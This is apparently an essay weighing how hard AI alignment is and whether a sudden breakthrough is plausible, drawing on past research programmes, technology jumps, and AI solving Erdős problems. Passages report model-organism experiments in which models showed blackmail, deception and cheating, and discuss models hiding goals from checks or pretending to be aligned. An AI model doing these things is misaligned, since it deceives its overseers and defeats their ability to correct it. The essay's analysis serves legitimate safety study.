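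OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 after both leaders left. In a newsletter, MIRI recounted Leike's complaint that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed and that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products." MIRI is a critic of OpenAI and Leike had just left the company, so this account may be one-sided. But the project was planned for four years and clearly ended after about one, and nothing suggests that it ended because somebody had refuted its approach.

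The team's failure to find a solution in one year is very weak evidence about whether one exists. Suppose that, if a solution exists, the team had a 10% chance of finding it in four years, with the same chance each year. Its chance in one year was then about 2.6%, so someone who started with a 50% probability that a solution exists should lower it to 49.3% after the failure.

The episode is more relevant to whether anyone will find a solution in time. Forecasters who expected a large company to pay for a four-year search should now trust such announcements less. Leike, at least, continued the work and now leads a team at Anthropic, another large AI company.

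### Training and interpretability

The methods that companies use have worked better than many researchers expected. In 2019, prominent AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, were still debating whether an AI could learn to understand human values. Many of the most impressive systems at the time had learned by trial and error in simulated environments. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself.

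Language models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of human values. Developers then train them further, for example on people's ratings of their answers. Anthropic also uses a *constitution*, a set of written principles, which works only because the model has already learned what words like "harmless" mean.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a long LessWrong essay from 2026, argues that some old worries no longer apply. Nobody could write down all of human values as a scoring rule, but any AI that can consult a language model can now get good answers about them. The writer adds that extinction was always more likely to come from an AI that understood people but didn't care about them. Learning from human text doesn't guarantee that an AI will care.

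Even so, this was a surprising positive development. It came from people trying to make AI more capable, not from an alignment program, so anyone who counted only alignment researchers' failures would have missed it.

Researchers have also learned to study misalignment in the laboratory. They deliberately create models that misbehave, then test whether a proposed remedy works on them. These models are called *model organisms*, after the fruit flies and other species that biologists study. In experiments designed to bring out bad behavior, researchers have observed blackmail, deception and cheating. These results are worrying, but they also give researchers examples of misbehavior to practice fixing.

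Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model instead of relying on its behavior. One skeptic who respected the work compared it to trying to make a nuclear reactor safe by doing fundamental physics with a particle collider two hours before someone turns the reactor on.

In September 2022, Yudkowsky opened a prediction market on whether, by the end of 2026, people would understand any useful pattern inside a large language model that would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. This was a fairly modest goal for interpretability, but he bet against it until the price fell to 25%. Researchers understand more now than they did then, but they still have no reliable way to read a model's goals or install particular ones.

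### What kinds of failure these were

Sorted by outcome, the record looks like this:

| Outcome | What researchers tried | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | A single reward that meets all of MIRI's shutdown requirements in every environment | Technical: a theorem rules it out |
| Abandoned | MIRI's 2017 program | Unknown, but partly lack of time |
| Abandoned | Superalignment | Organizational |
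| Stalled | MIRI's Agent Foundations research | Lack of time, and no clear use in real systems |
| Stalled | Eliciting latent knowledge | Technical: no proposal worked in the worst case |
| Partly successful | Training on human text, ratings and written principles | Works fairly well on current models |
| Partly successful | Interpretability | Some understanding, but no reliable way to read or set goals |
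| Never tried at scale | Amplification and debate | Technical problems and limited effort |

Only the first row is a clear refutation, and it doesn't rule out other designs. The record therefore counts against the claim that researchers have tried everything and shown that it fails. It also gives little reason for optimism, since after more than twenty years nobody has a method that researchers generally expect to work on superhuman AI.

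### How much work has gone into it

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* roughly estimates the total effort between 2001 and 2026 at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. A published count of safety researchers covered only official full-time workers, so the writer asked versions of Claude and ChatGPT for estimates that included everyone else.

The lowest estimate was about 3,500 to 7,900 person-years and the highest about 12,000 to 26,000, so the two don't overlap. The writer couldn't find a clear reason for the difference. The final range runs from the lowest figure to the highest, with 100 to 1,200 person-years added for research into how language models learn.

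The writer also guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% done. Taken literally, this means that a solution needs five to ten times the effort so far, or between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years in total. Researchers would have to double their cumulative effort two or three more times. The writer expects superintelligence in perhaps 5 to 20 years and thinks the field is very unlikely to finish by then at its present rate. The writer therefore recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, delaying superintelligence.

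This assumes that past work counts towards the solution. If alignment depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, the field could be 0% done after 27,000 person-years and finished a year later. The writer accepts that much of the work would then have been a waste, or at best a preliminary exploration.

But the writer doubts that alignment needs a single breakthrough. Engineers made flying and nuclear power safer by adding one precaution after another, and people may be able to solve alignment the same way. The difficulty may be somewhere between that of steam-engine safety and that of the Apollo program.

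### Optimists and pessimists in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have become much more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects current methods to be enough. David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

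Both think current models are better aligned than they had feared. Garriga-Alonso also argues that capabilities have grown smoothly and that new models are too expensive for one to suddenly get far ahead of the rest. Developers can therefore fail many times and learn from their mistakes, contrary to what Yudkowsky expects.

A blogger who isn't an alignment researcher went through *AGI Ruin* point by point in 2026 and came away less impressed by it. The blogger thought events had fitted Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano had expected AI to speed up science and engineering first by doing short tasks alongside people, which is roughly what happened. The sudden jump in capabilities that Yudkowsky feared had not yet come. AI agents also generally follow new instructions when you change them halfway through a job.

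Some people replied that this missed the point, because *AGI Ruin* is about much more powerful AI. The danger could stay near zero for years and then rise steeply, even if capabilities grew at a constant rate. One person also noted that developers' checks for hidden goals rely partly on models being too weak to hide them, so the checks get less reliable as models improve.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work, titled his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Transformer reports that he thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, and nobody has seen how current methods will cope with that. Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects many methods to start breaking down once they are.

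Both sides think current models are fairly well behaved, but they disagree about whether this will last. The numbers they give are answers to different questions.

Dalrymple's figure is for extinction. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Greenblatt thinks people could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7% if they tried much harder than they do now, with international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

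New test results may not settle the disagreement, because both sides could cite the same result as support. For example, a company might cancel the release of a new model because it didn't reliably stay within its developers' limits in internal tests.

An optimist could point out that the tests worked and that the company acted on them. More training might also fix the problem. A pessimist could reply that keeping to such limits is a large part of being aligned, and that current methods would have failed to make even a model that people could still test do so.

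### How biased is the record?

Some failures never become public. MIRI kept most of its work after 2017 private and warned that what it did publish was unrepresentative. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep research to themselves. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company, and those who refused risked losing their shares. It later told former employees it wouldn't enforce the agreements.

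If many failures are hidden, researchers have explored more approaches than outsiders can see, which weakens the argument that hardly anyone has looked. Other people may also waste effort repeating those failures. But private work could include partial successes too, so secrecy isn't clear evidence for or against a sudden breakthrough.

The people who comment on progress are also a self-selected group. People who think alignment is hopeless are unlikely to work at an AI company, and those who think it is easy may not choose one that emphasizes safety. The researchers whom Transformer quotes give a good picture of the arguments, but not of how common each view is.

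Successes on current models may be the largest source of bias, because many methods that would fail on superhuman AI should still work today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has a 50% chance of working on superhuman AI. If it will work there, it has a 95% chance of working on current models, and if it won't, an 80% chance. Seeing it work today then raises the 50% to only 54%, while seeing it fail lowers it to 20%.

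With these numbers, a failure on a current model is much more informative than a success. Researchers can make successes more informative by designing harder tests, which is one purpose of model organisms. If a method that won't work on superhuman AI had only a 40% chance of passing, a pass would raise the probability that the method will work on superhuman AI from 50% to 70%. But as Yudkowsky has objected, researchers can only test for the problems they foresee.

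## How suddenly have other long-open problems been solved?

Many problems have stayed open for years despite serious work. Their history gives forecasters a rough idea of how long such problems take to solve and how often the solution comes suddenly.

### How long mathematical conjectures last

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that somebody believes but nobody has proved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates how long conjectures stay open, using a list that she and her colleagues compiled from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. They recorded when each conjecture was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved.

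The average age at which mathematicians resolved these conjectures would underestimate how long conjectures take to resolve, because it leaves out those still open. Bergal used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients in a trial are still alive at the end. Suppose there are ten conjectures and somebody proves one after 20 years, so 90% are still open. Another is 30 years old and unproved, so it leaves the calculation at that age without counting as solved. If somebody then proves one of the remaining eight after 40 years, the estimated share still open is 90% × 7/8, or about 79%.

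Bergal's results closely fit a constant rate with a half-life of 117 years. Mathematicians resolve half of the conjectures in the first 117 years, half of the rest in the next 117, and so on. That gives these chances for any one conjecture that is still open:

| Period | Chance that somebody resolves it |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 3% |
| 10 years | 6% |
| 20 years | 11% |
| 50 years | 26% |

At this rate, about 86% of conjectures are still open after 25 years, so it isn't surprising that alignment is still unsolved. The failure to solve it so far is weak evidence that it is harder than a typical famous conjecture. But a typical famous conjecture is very unlikely to be solved within a decade.

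The constant rate is a little odd. If some conjectures are much harder than others, mathematicians should solve the easy ones first and make slower progress on the rest. Perhaps growth in the number of mathematicians made up for this, or perhaps the list is biased.

Bergal admits that the data may be biased in several ways. People may have forgotten old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the typical wait look too short. They may also pay more attention to conjectures that were especially hard to solve, which would make the wait look too long. Recently solved conjectures are probably easier to remember. The last hundred years of the curve also rest on few data points.

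Even an unbiased rate might not apply to alignment. A mathematician can resolve a conjecture by disproving it, but a proof that alignment is impossible wouldn't give anyone a method. The list also predates the recent wave of mathematics done by AI systems. And years are a poor measure of effort, since hundreds of people work on some conjectures and hardly anyone works on others. I would treat the 6% per decade as a starting estimate that better evidence could easily change.

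### How often technology jumps

The conjecture data concern timing. The best evidence on suddenness is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a record has been rising by 2 units a year, and somebody beats it by 200 units five years after it was last set. That is 100 years' progress in 5 years, so the jump counts as 95 years.

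The researchers examined 38 trends, including the height of the tallest buildings and the speed of travel across the Atlantic. They found jumps of more than ten years' progress in 20 trends and more than a century's in 15. Some of these jumps were hard to distinguish from noise in patchy old records. Twelve trends had a jump of more than a century that was clearly a break with the past, and ten events caused all of these clear jumps.

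On average, the technology trends studied had one clear jump of a century's worth of progress per thousand years, but such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the average trend. These figures probably exaggerate how often technology jumps, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The 14% is a possible starting point for estimating how likely a solution to alignment is to come suddenly, if one comes. However, alignment has no agreed measure of progress that would let anyone detect a jump.

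*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, surprisingly few of which began with a brilliant idea. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer thought such a large ship was a good idea, but it never filled its cargo holds. In the First World War, the Germans built a gun that fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody had thought it worth building.

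Superconductors are a better example for optimists. They carry electricity without resistance if they are cold enough. From 1911 onwards, researchers slowly found ones that worked at higher temperatures. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986, researchers found an unexpected ceramic that worked at around that temperature, and the next year a related material worked at over 90 kelvin. At the old rate, that progress would have taken 140 years, and the limit physicists had accepted turned out not to apply.

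The 1986 discovery was surprising mainly because of the material, and its temperature was not far above the trend. The big jump in temperature came a year later. An alignment breakthrough might likewise begin with a modest result and become impressive only when others extend it. Grace also found that jumps often accompany a change in the speed of progress. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as at least one of the changes.

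Jumps were much more common in features such as an object's size than in measures of how well a technology did its main job. Grace and her colleagues found no substantial jumps in the two AI trends they checked, image recognition and chess. Even penicillin, an extremely important invention, did not cause a sharp break in the trend of American deaths from syphilis. Grace leaves open whether insights cause more jumps than ordinary development does.

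### Flight and Fermat's Last Theorem

In 1901, after a disappointing season of glider tests, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers made their first powered flight in 1903. Wilbur told this story in a 1908 speech and said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since.

The mistake shows that even an expert working on a problem can be badly wrong about how close the solution is. But people remember the story because the Wrights succeeded, and plenty of equally gloomy inventors must have failed and been forgotten. Nate Soares cited anecdotes about the Wrights in a passage introducing *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, while arguing that AGI could be near. He conceded that the world might look much the same when a technology is still a little further off.

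The Wright brothers' progress between 1901 and 1903 was fairly gradual. Wilbur had already thought of steering an aircraft by twisting its wings, reportedly while fiddling with a long cardboard box in his bicycle shop in 1899. After the failures of 1901, the brothers built a small wind tunnel, tested a couple of hundred wing shapes and found that the published figures they had relied on were wrong. They then built a better glider and learned to control it, but they still needed an engine and propellers.

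The Wright brothers' first powered flight, in 1903, lasted 12 seconds. By 1905, they could stay up for more than half an hour, but many people didn't believe them until they flew in public in 1908, so their progress looked sudden to newspaper readers in France.

Aircraft also caused one of the ten large jumps in the AI Impacts survey. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop, about four times as fast as the quickest liner. Aircraft had been improving for 16 years, but none of that progress affected the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Partial alignment methods could work the same way, remaining inadequate until one more improvement makes the combination good enough. Someone tracking the range of aircraft could have predicted that they would take the Atlantic record.

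Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was sudden in a different way. Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that no cube is the sum of two cubes of positive whole numbers, and that the same holds for every higher power. If Bergal's rate is right, about 12% of conjectures last as long as this one. In the 1980s, Gerhard Frey and Ken Ribet showed that Fermat's claim would follow from the Taniyama-Shimura conjecture. Wiles then worked on that conjecture for about seven years, mostly in secret, and announced a proof at the end of a series of lectures in June 1993.

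Andrew Wiles's announcement that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem astonished almost everyone, but he had worked on the proof for years, and it contained a gap. He and his former student Richard Taylor spent about a year trying to repair it. In September 1994, while trying to understand exactly why his method failed, Wiles suddenly saw that it could rescue another approach he had abandoned earlier. This idea solved the remaining problem, but it depended on his deep understanding of two failed attempts.

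Both cases give mild reason to hope that abandoned approaches can still succeed, but much less reason to hope that somebody will solve alignment without earlier work to build on. Outsiders may also mistake a sudden announcement for a sudden idea, especially when researchers work in secret, as AI companies often do.

### Do hard problems need a great insight?

In *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*, AI researcher Richard Ngo argues for the claim in the title and proposes a test for claimed breakthroughs. Listeners don't have to agree at once that an idea solves the problem, but they should easily see that it would be a big insight if true. Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration passes this test. Ngo also points to Scott Aaronson's advice for spotting false solutions to P versus NP, which includes checking whether the paper clearly explains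 how it gets past the barriers that stopped earlier attempts.

Ngo then applies his test to several ideas behind existing alignment research and finds none strong enough for the hard version of the problem. One is that people can supervise a complex task by breaking it into parts. He has become less impressed by this idea because people already do this whenever they evaluate something, so the hard part is explaining how to break up the task. Another is that an AI unsure of what people want will accept correction, but he doesn't believe it will.

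He demands so much because he thinks training an AI to be more capable also tends to make it misaligned. Someone who tries many variations without a powerful guiding idea may therefore be more likely to find a method whose flaw they can no longer see than one that works. This is an important difference from most AI research, where people try things and keep whatever improves the results.

Ngo gives counterexamples to his own rule. When Alan Turing first described his abstract computing machine, a reasonable listener might not have known whether it was important or just complicated. Physicists first treated the quantum, the idea that energy comes in fixed amounts, as a trick to make the equations work. If his rule would have led people to dismiss these ideas, it could also lead them to dismiss a good idea about alignment.

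Adam Shimi, who wrote about productive mistakes, thought the test was too strict because Ngo judged Darwin and Einstein by their finished theories but Turing by his first draft. Shimi expects that anyone who traces a great theory back far enough will find a crucial step that didn't look like a great insight. He thinks Darwin, Einstein and the others relied on clumsy, incorrect models while developing their theories and later threw those models away. He offered this as a prediction about the history of science and asked for counterexamples.

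Ngo liked the point about productive mistakes, but answered that he wasn't thinking only of finished theories. The insights he had in mind needed months or years of further work, and Darwin's needed decades. By the end they mostly agreed. Ngo mainly wanted researchers to say whether they have an idea that might solve alignment or are just pursuing their best lead.

I think Shimi is right about how researchers reach an insight and Ngo is right about what to ask of a finished solution. If so, lacking a striking idea is not enough reason to drop a line of work. But when someone claims to have solved alignment, it is fair to ask what they understood that everyone else missed.

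Another objection is that alignment is engineering, because researchers are trying to make something rather than understand something that already exists, as scientists do. Engineers put people into space by improving and combining thousands of parts, and it would be strange to ask which part solved the hard problem. Ngo accepts that alignment may turn out like this, though he thinks Yudkowsky would strongly disagree.

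### Olah's scale of difficulty

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, drew a widely shared diagram of how hard alignment might be. The five levels on its scale are trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. People disagree about how likely each level is, and one person can consider several of them possible.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger says that alignment is trivial or about as hard as the steam engine if developers only have to train away bad behavior that they can easily detect. He thinks it is still very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program. He is somewhat skeptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, but thinks it could come close.

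*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to put numbers on the scale. The writer asked Claude for rough estimates of how many person-years each problem took, so the figures are useful only for comparing orders of magnitude:

| Problem | Period | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines reasonably safe | about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
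| P versus NP, still unsolved | since 1971 | 3,000–6,000 |

P versus NP is higher than Apollo on Olah's scale, even though far less work has gone into it. Up to Apollo, the scale mostly measures how much work a problem needs, but above that it measures how much the problem depends on a new way of thinking that money can't reliably buy. A sudden breakthrough is therefore necessary only in the upper part of the scale, although it could help anywhere below "impossible".

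Alignment has received an estimated 3,600 to 27,000 person-years of work so far, comparable to the totals for steam safety and P versus NP. The low estimate matches the work done on steam safety by about 1870, when engineers had safety valves and physicists were still working out thermodynamics. The high estimate would have been enough, or nearly enough, to finish the work on steam safety. The same range of effort took rocketry only to between 1945 and 1954, when the best missiles could fly about 200 miles.

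The essay's writer thinks alignment is somewhat further along than rocketry was in 1954, partly because investors are already betting that companies can build AGI and control it. That reason seems weak to me, because investors' confidence shows how much people want the product and is little evidence of how far safety research has come.

The effort comparisons show that a problem can be solvable without a breakthrough and still take too long. Ten thousand full-time researchers would need about 350 years to solve a problem that took as much work as Apollo. Governments could shorten that by hiring many more people, as the United States did for Apollo, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money. But no government has tried anything similar for alignment.

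Steam safety mostly built up in layers, which is how the essay's writer expects alignment to go. Boiler inspectors account for about two thirds of the estimated work and thermodynamics for less than a tenth, yet good steam safety would have been difficult without thermodynamics. Even a problem solved mostly through patient inspection may depend on a few ideas that can take very little of the total effort.

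The essay argues that to place alignment near P versus NP, you need to believe both that most current work won't help with superhuman AI and that a solution depends on some abstract advance that few or no people are working on. Many pessimists believe both. The essay's writer doubts it, but can't rule out that some dangers will remain unfixable without such an advance.

### The time between an idea and its safe use

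Even a sudden idea would need further work. Yudkowsky warned that a miracle in alignment would not be "an instant miracle". He was describing a project that was ahead of its rivals and might have two years to work. He thought that if the project published its progress along the way, another group might need only three more months to build AGI without the safety work.

He therefore wanted the world to have trustworthy teams, able to run large AI projects in private, before anyone had the idea those teams would use. With such teams in place, the world could use a breakthrough that would otherwise come too late.

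The delay varies enormously from case to case:

| Case | Early success or discovery | Working result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Announcement with a gap, 1993 | Repaired proof, 1994 | 1 year |
| Powered flight | 12-second flight, 1903 | Flights of over half an hour, 1905 | 2 years |
| Nuclear weapons | Discovery of fission, 1938 | First bombs, 1945 | 7 years |
| Atlantic telegraph | Cable that worked for about a month, 1858 | Lasting cable, 1866 | 8 years |

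These cases aren't a random sample, and all of them ended in success. The atomic bomb took seven years even though the American project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Most of the delay in laying a working transatlantic telegraph cable apparently came from a lack of support after the first cable failed. The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts and kept raising money when others had lost interest. By Grace's account, his persistence may have brought fast communication across the Atlantic years earlier than it would otherwise have come.

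A good idea can also go unused because nobody sees its value. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives an example from neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. Each unit in a network passes its result through a function. For decades, researchers mostly used S-shaped functions, which made networks with many layers hard to train. A much simpler function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, works far better. Kunihiko Fukushima used it in a network in 1969, but it became standard only around 2011.

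The key idea for solving alignment might similarly already be in an old paper. That would mean a solution exists, but it wouldn't help if people recognized the idea forty years too late.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even an easy problem could kill everyone. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot didn't build a steam-powered vehicle until 1769. He left out brakes, which stationary pumps hadn't needed, and is said to have crashed into a wall. In the essay's thought experiment, readers have to build that vehicle in 1765, and any serious mistake will kill them.

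An AI developer could face the same difficulty when moving from a nearly dangerous model to a dangerous one. The old methods might fail in a way that a little tinkering would fix, but the developer might not get the chance. A company that knows how to align its system could also skip the work for fear of losing a race.

Several readers thought this misread Olah's scale. The scale should already include the difficulty of the last step, so if a method works only until then, alignment was harder than the steam engine. One also objected that the essay moves too quickly from "possible" to "likely". Any new model could fail in a new way, but that doesn't make such a failure probable each time, particularly if developers can test many smaller models first. These are good objections to the essay's title, which continues "then we likely still die". They don't remove the worry about time, since a developer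 can run out of it at any level of difficulty.

### One try or many?

Even if alignment has to work on the first critical try, as Yudkowsky claims, researchers can still fail as often as they like with weak systems.

Garriga-Alonso expects that developers will also survive their failures with stronger systems. According to Transformer, his reasons are that progress is smooth, new models are expensive, and models improve fairly slowly during training. Jan Leike similarly says that Anthropic can improve its safeguards step by step as its models improve.

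A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose each try has a probability *q* of success, and each failure has a probability *d* of being fatal. If the failure isn't fatal, people try again. The chance that they succeed before a fatal failure is

q / [q + (1 − q)d]

| Chance that a failure is fatal | If each try has a 5% chance of success | If each try has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 30% |
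| 50% | 10% | 46% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 1% | 84% | 98% |

Someone who can survive failures and try again can have better odds with a poor method than someone who has a good method but only one try. Learning from each failure improves the odds further. Much of the disagreement about whether alignment needs a breakthrough is about *d*.

The table sets no limit on the number of tries. With a 5% chance of success per try and a 1% chance that a failure is fatal, the overall chance of success is 39% with ten tries, compared with 84% without a limit. A deadline can therefore be a serious problem even for someone who agrees with Garriga-Alonso about survival.

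The model also assumes that people notice when they have failed. Hubinger points out that developers can fix today's misaligned models because the misbehavior is easy to see. Once models are too sophisticated for people to check, or good enough at pretending to be aligned, developers will need a training method they can trust without confirming the result. He calls this "one-shotting" alignment. He expects the best evidence for such a method to come from careful tests on "model organisms", which are models deliberately made misaligned.

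Garriga-Alonso's evidence comes from models that people can still largely understand and correct. Dario Amodei thinks problems are particularly likely when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it then has many more ways to act, including hiding what it does. Smooth progress up to that point would make the change easier to prepare for, but wouldn't guarantee that the first serious failure afterward was survivable.

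If failures stay visible and survivable, developers may solve alignment gradually, without a breakthrough. Otherwise, researchers will have to find a new idea early enough to test it on weaker systems, and it will have to keep working on stronger systems, where a failure could be catastrophic.

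## Could AI systems find what people have missed?

People have made nearly all of the failed attempts at alignment so far. Those failures may reflect the limits of human researchers more than the difficulty of the problem, and an AI system that thinks differently might succeed.

Bayes' rule supports part of this argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solution had a 50% chance of existing and that people had an 80% chance of finding it if it did. After they search and fail, the chance that it exists falls to about 17%. Using AI for the next search doesn't change that figure, because it doesn't change how thorough the earlier search was. But the next search's chance of success depends on what AI can find. If AI has the same blind spots as people, it will probably find nothing. If it can find half of the solutions that people miss, it has about an 8% chance of success.

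The 80% may be too high, though. If AI systems solve problems in other fields that experts had failed to solve for decades, human searches were probably less thorough than they seemed. Lowering the 80% to 50% doubles the chance that a solution exists, to 33%.

Mathematics is a good place to test this because it has thousands of unsolved problems, and AI systems began solving well-known ones in 2026.

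### A problem from 1931

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems before his death in 1996. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. AI companies and hobbyists test models on the unsolved ones.

In Problem 1 on Bloom's list, you choose some whole numbers so that no two different groups of them have the same total. The goal is to find how small the largest number can be. With four numbers, 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest number is smaller.

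If you start at 1 and keep doubling, a list of *n* numbers ends at half of 2ⁿ, so a list of twenty ends at 524,288. Mathematicians have found lists that end at about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that there is some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ that no such list can end below, however long it is. The conjecture dates from 1931, when he was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem".

He was wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found a disproof. It shows that for any fraction you name, some list falls below it. The proof doesn't establish how long that list has to be, but a little more work could probably do so.

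Astra also settled a question about coloring infinite networks, and the answer was again the opposite of what Erdős and his two co-authors expected. The argument is elementary, meaning that it needs no advanced methods, but people hadn't found it in at least thirty years.

The best-known case is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026 with tools from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians improved the result within weeks and used related techniques on other problems.

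In all three cases, the expected answer was wrong, so anyone trying to prove it was bound to fail, and the years spent trying were no evidence that the question was hard. Optimists suspect a shared mistake of this sort in alignment. But these three successes were picked out afterwards, so they don't show how often an AI finds such a mistake.

### How often AI systems succeed

The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. To measure how often AI succeeds, Bloom and the research group Epoch AI chose 68 conjectures in advance from the 652 problems still open on his site. Bloom picked the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult, and a human solution to any of them would have been publishable in a high-level journal.

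Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two and the other four solved none. Its disproof of Problem 1 cost $405, so it didn't count.

All five models failed on the most famous problems in the set. One is whether 4/*n* can be written as the sum of three different fractions with 1 on top for every whole number *n* above 2. For example, 4/5 is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Another is to find the fewest colors needed to paint an infinite plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same color. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7.

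Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with more money. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000. On those five, 14 of its 20 completed attempts succeeded. It also tried 56 of the other conjectures between two and five times each, and all 172 of those attempts failed.

Astra tended to either solve a problem consistently or fail at it consistently, so running it again rarely helped. Similarly, a hundred research projects that share five ideas amount to about five attempts. If AI systems fail at alignment in the same way, a thousand copies of one model may be equivalent to far fewer than a thousand researchers.

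Two earlier searches by Google DeepMind had low success rates as well:

| Search | Tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 conjectures | 4, plus forgotten solutions to 9 more |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 statements, which clearly settled 4 problems |
| Epoch AI, fixed budget | 68 conjectures | 2 |
| Epoch AI, all attempts | 68 conjectures | 5 |

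On 1 September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) described AI breakthroughs in mathematics as "real but still fairly uncommon". But by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them through a single release by OpenAI.

Epoch AI also keeps a wider set of 50 open problems from several areas of mathematics. Each asks for an object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that is hard to find but easy for a computer to test. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), the set is meant to help tell major results from minor ones. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so no AI could be sure of a perfect score. Writing a good test can be hard even in mathematics. In July 2026, Epoch AI dropped two of the problems because the programs written to check the answers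 might not have recognized a correct one.

### Which of OpenAI's results people have checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The company sorted them into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but that isn't a success rate, because a group of results may not correspond to one problem and OpenAI published only what it considered significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians also suspect the model generated some of the questions itself. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

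About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. People have to check the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) says the error ruined an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

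OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians, but the group hasn't endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects some serious errors. He is more doubtful about how the model got the results. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises people to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

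A bigger claim followed on 26 October, when OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. This is the first half of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. Five physicists reviewed the proof and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean version stated the right problem, but they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

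That proof builds on work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that Balaban's program was very complex but had no obvious obstacles. He believes ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. Yudkowsky made a similar point about alignment in 2021, saying that ten more people like Christiano might get something right. If alignment's stalled programs mainly need more people of that caliber, AI could do the work such people would do. Witten thinks the other half of the prize problem, which has no such earlier work to build on, is still far from a solution.

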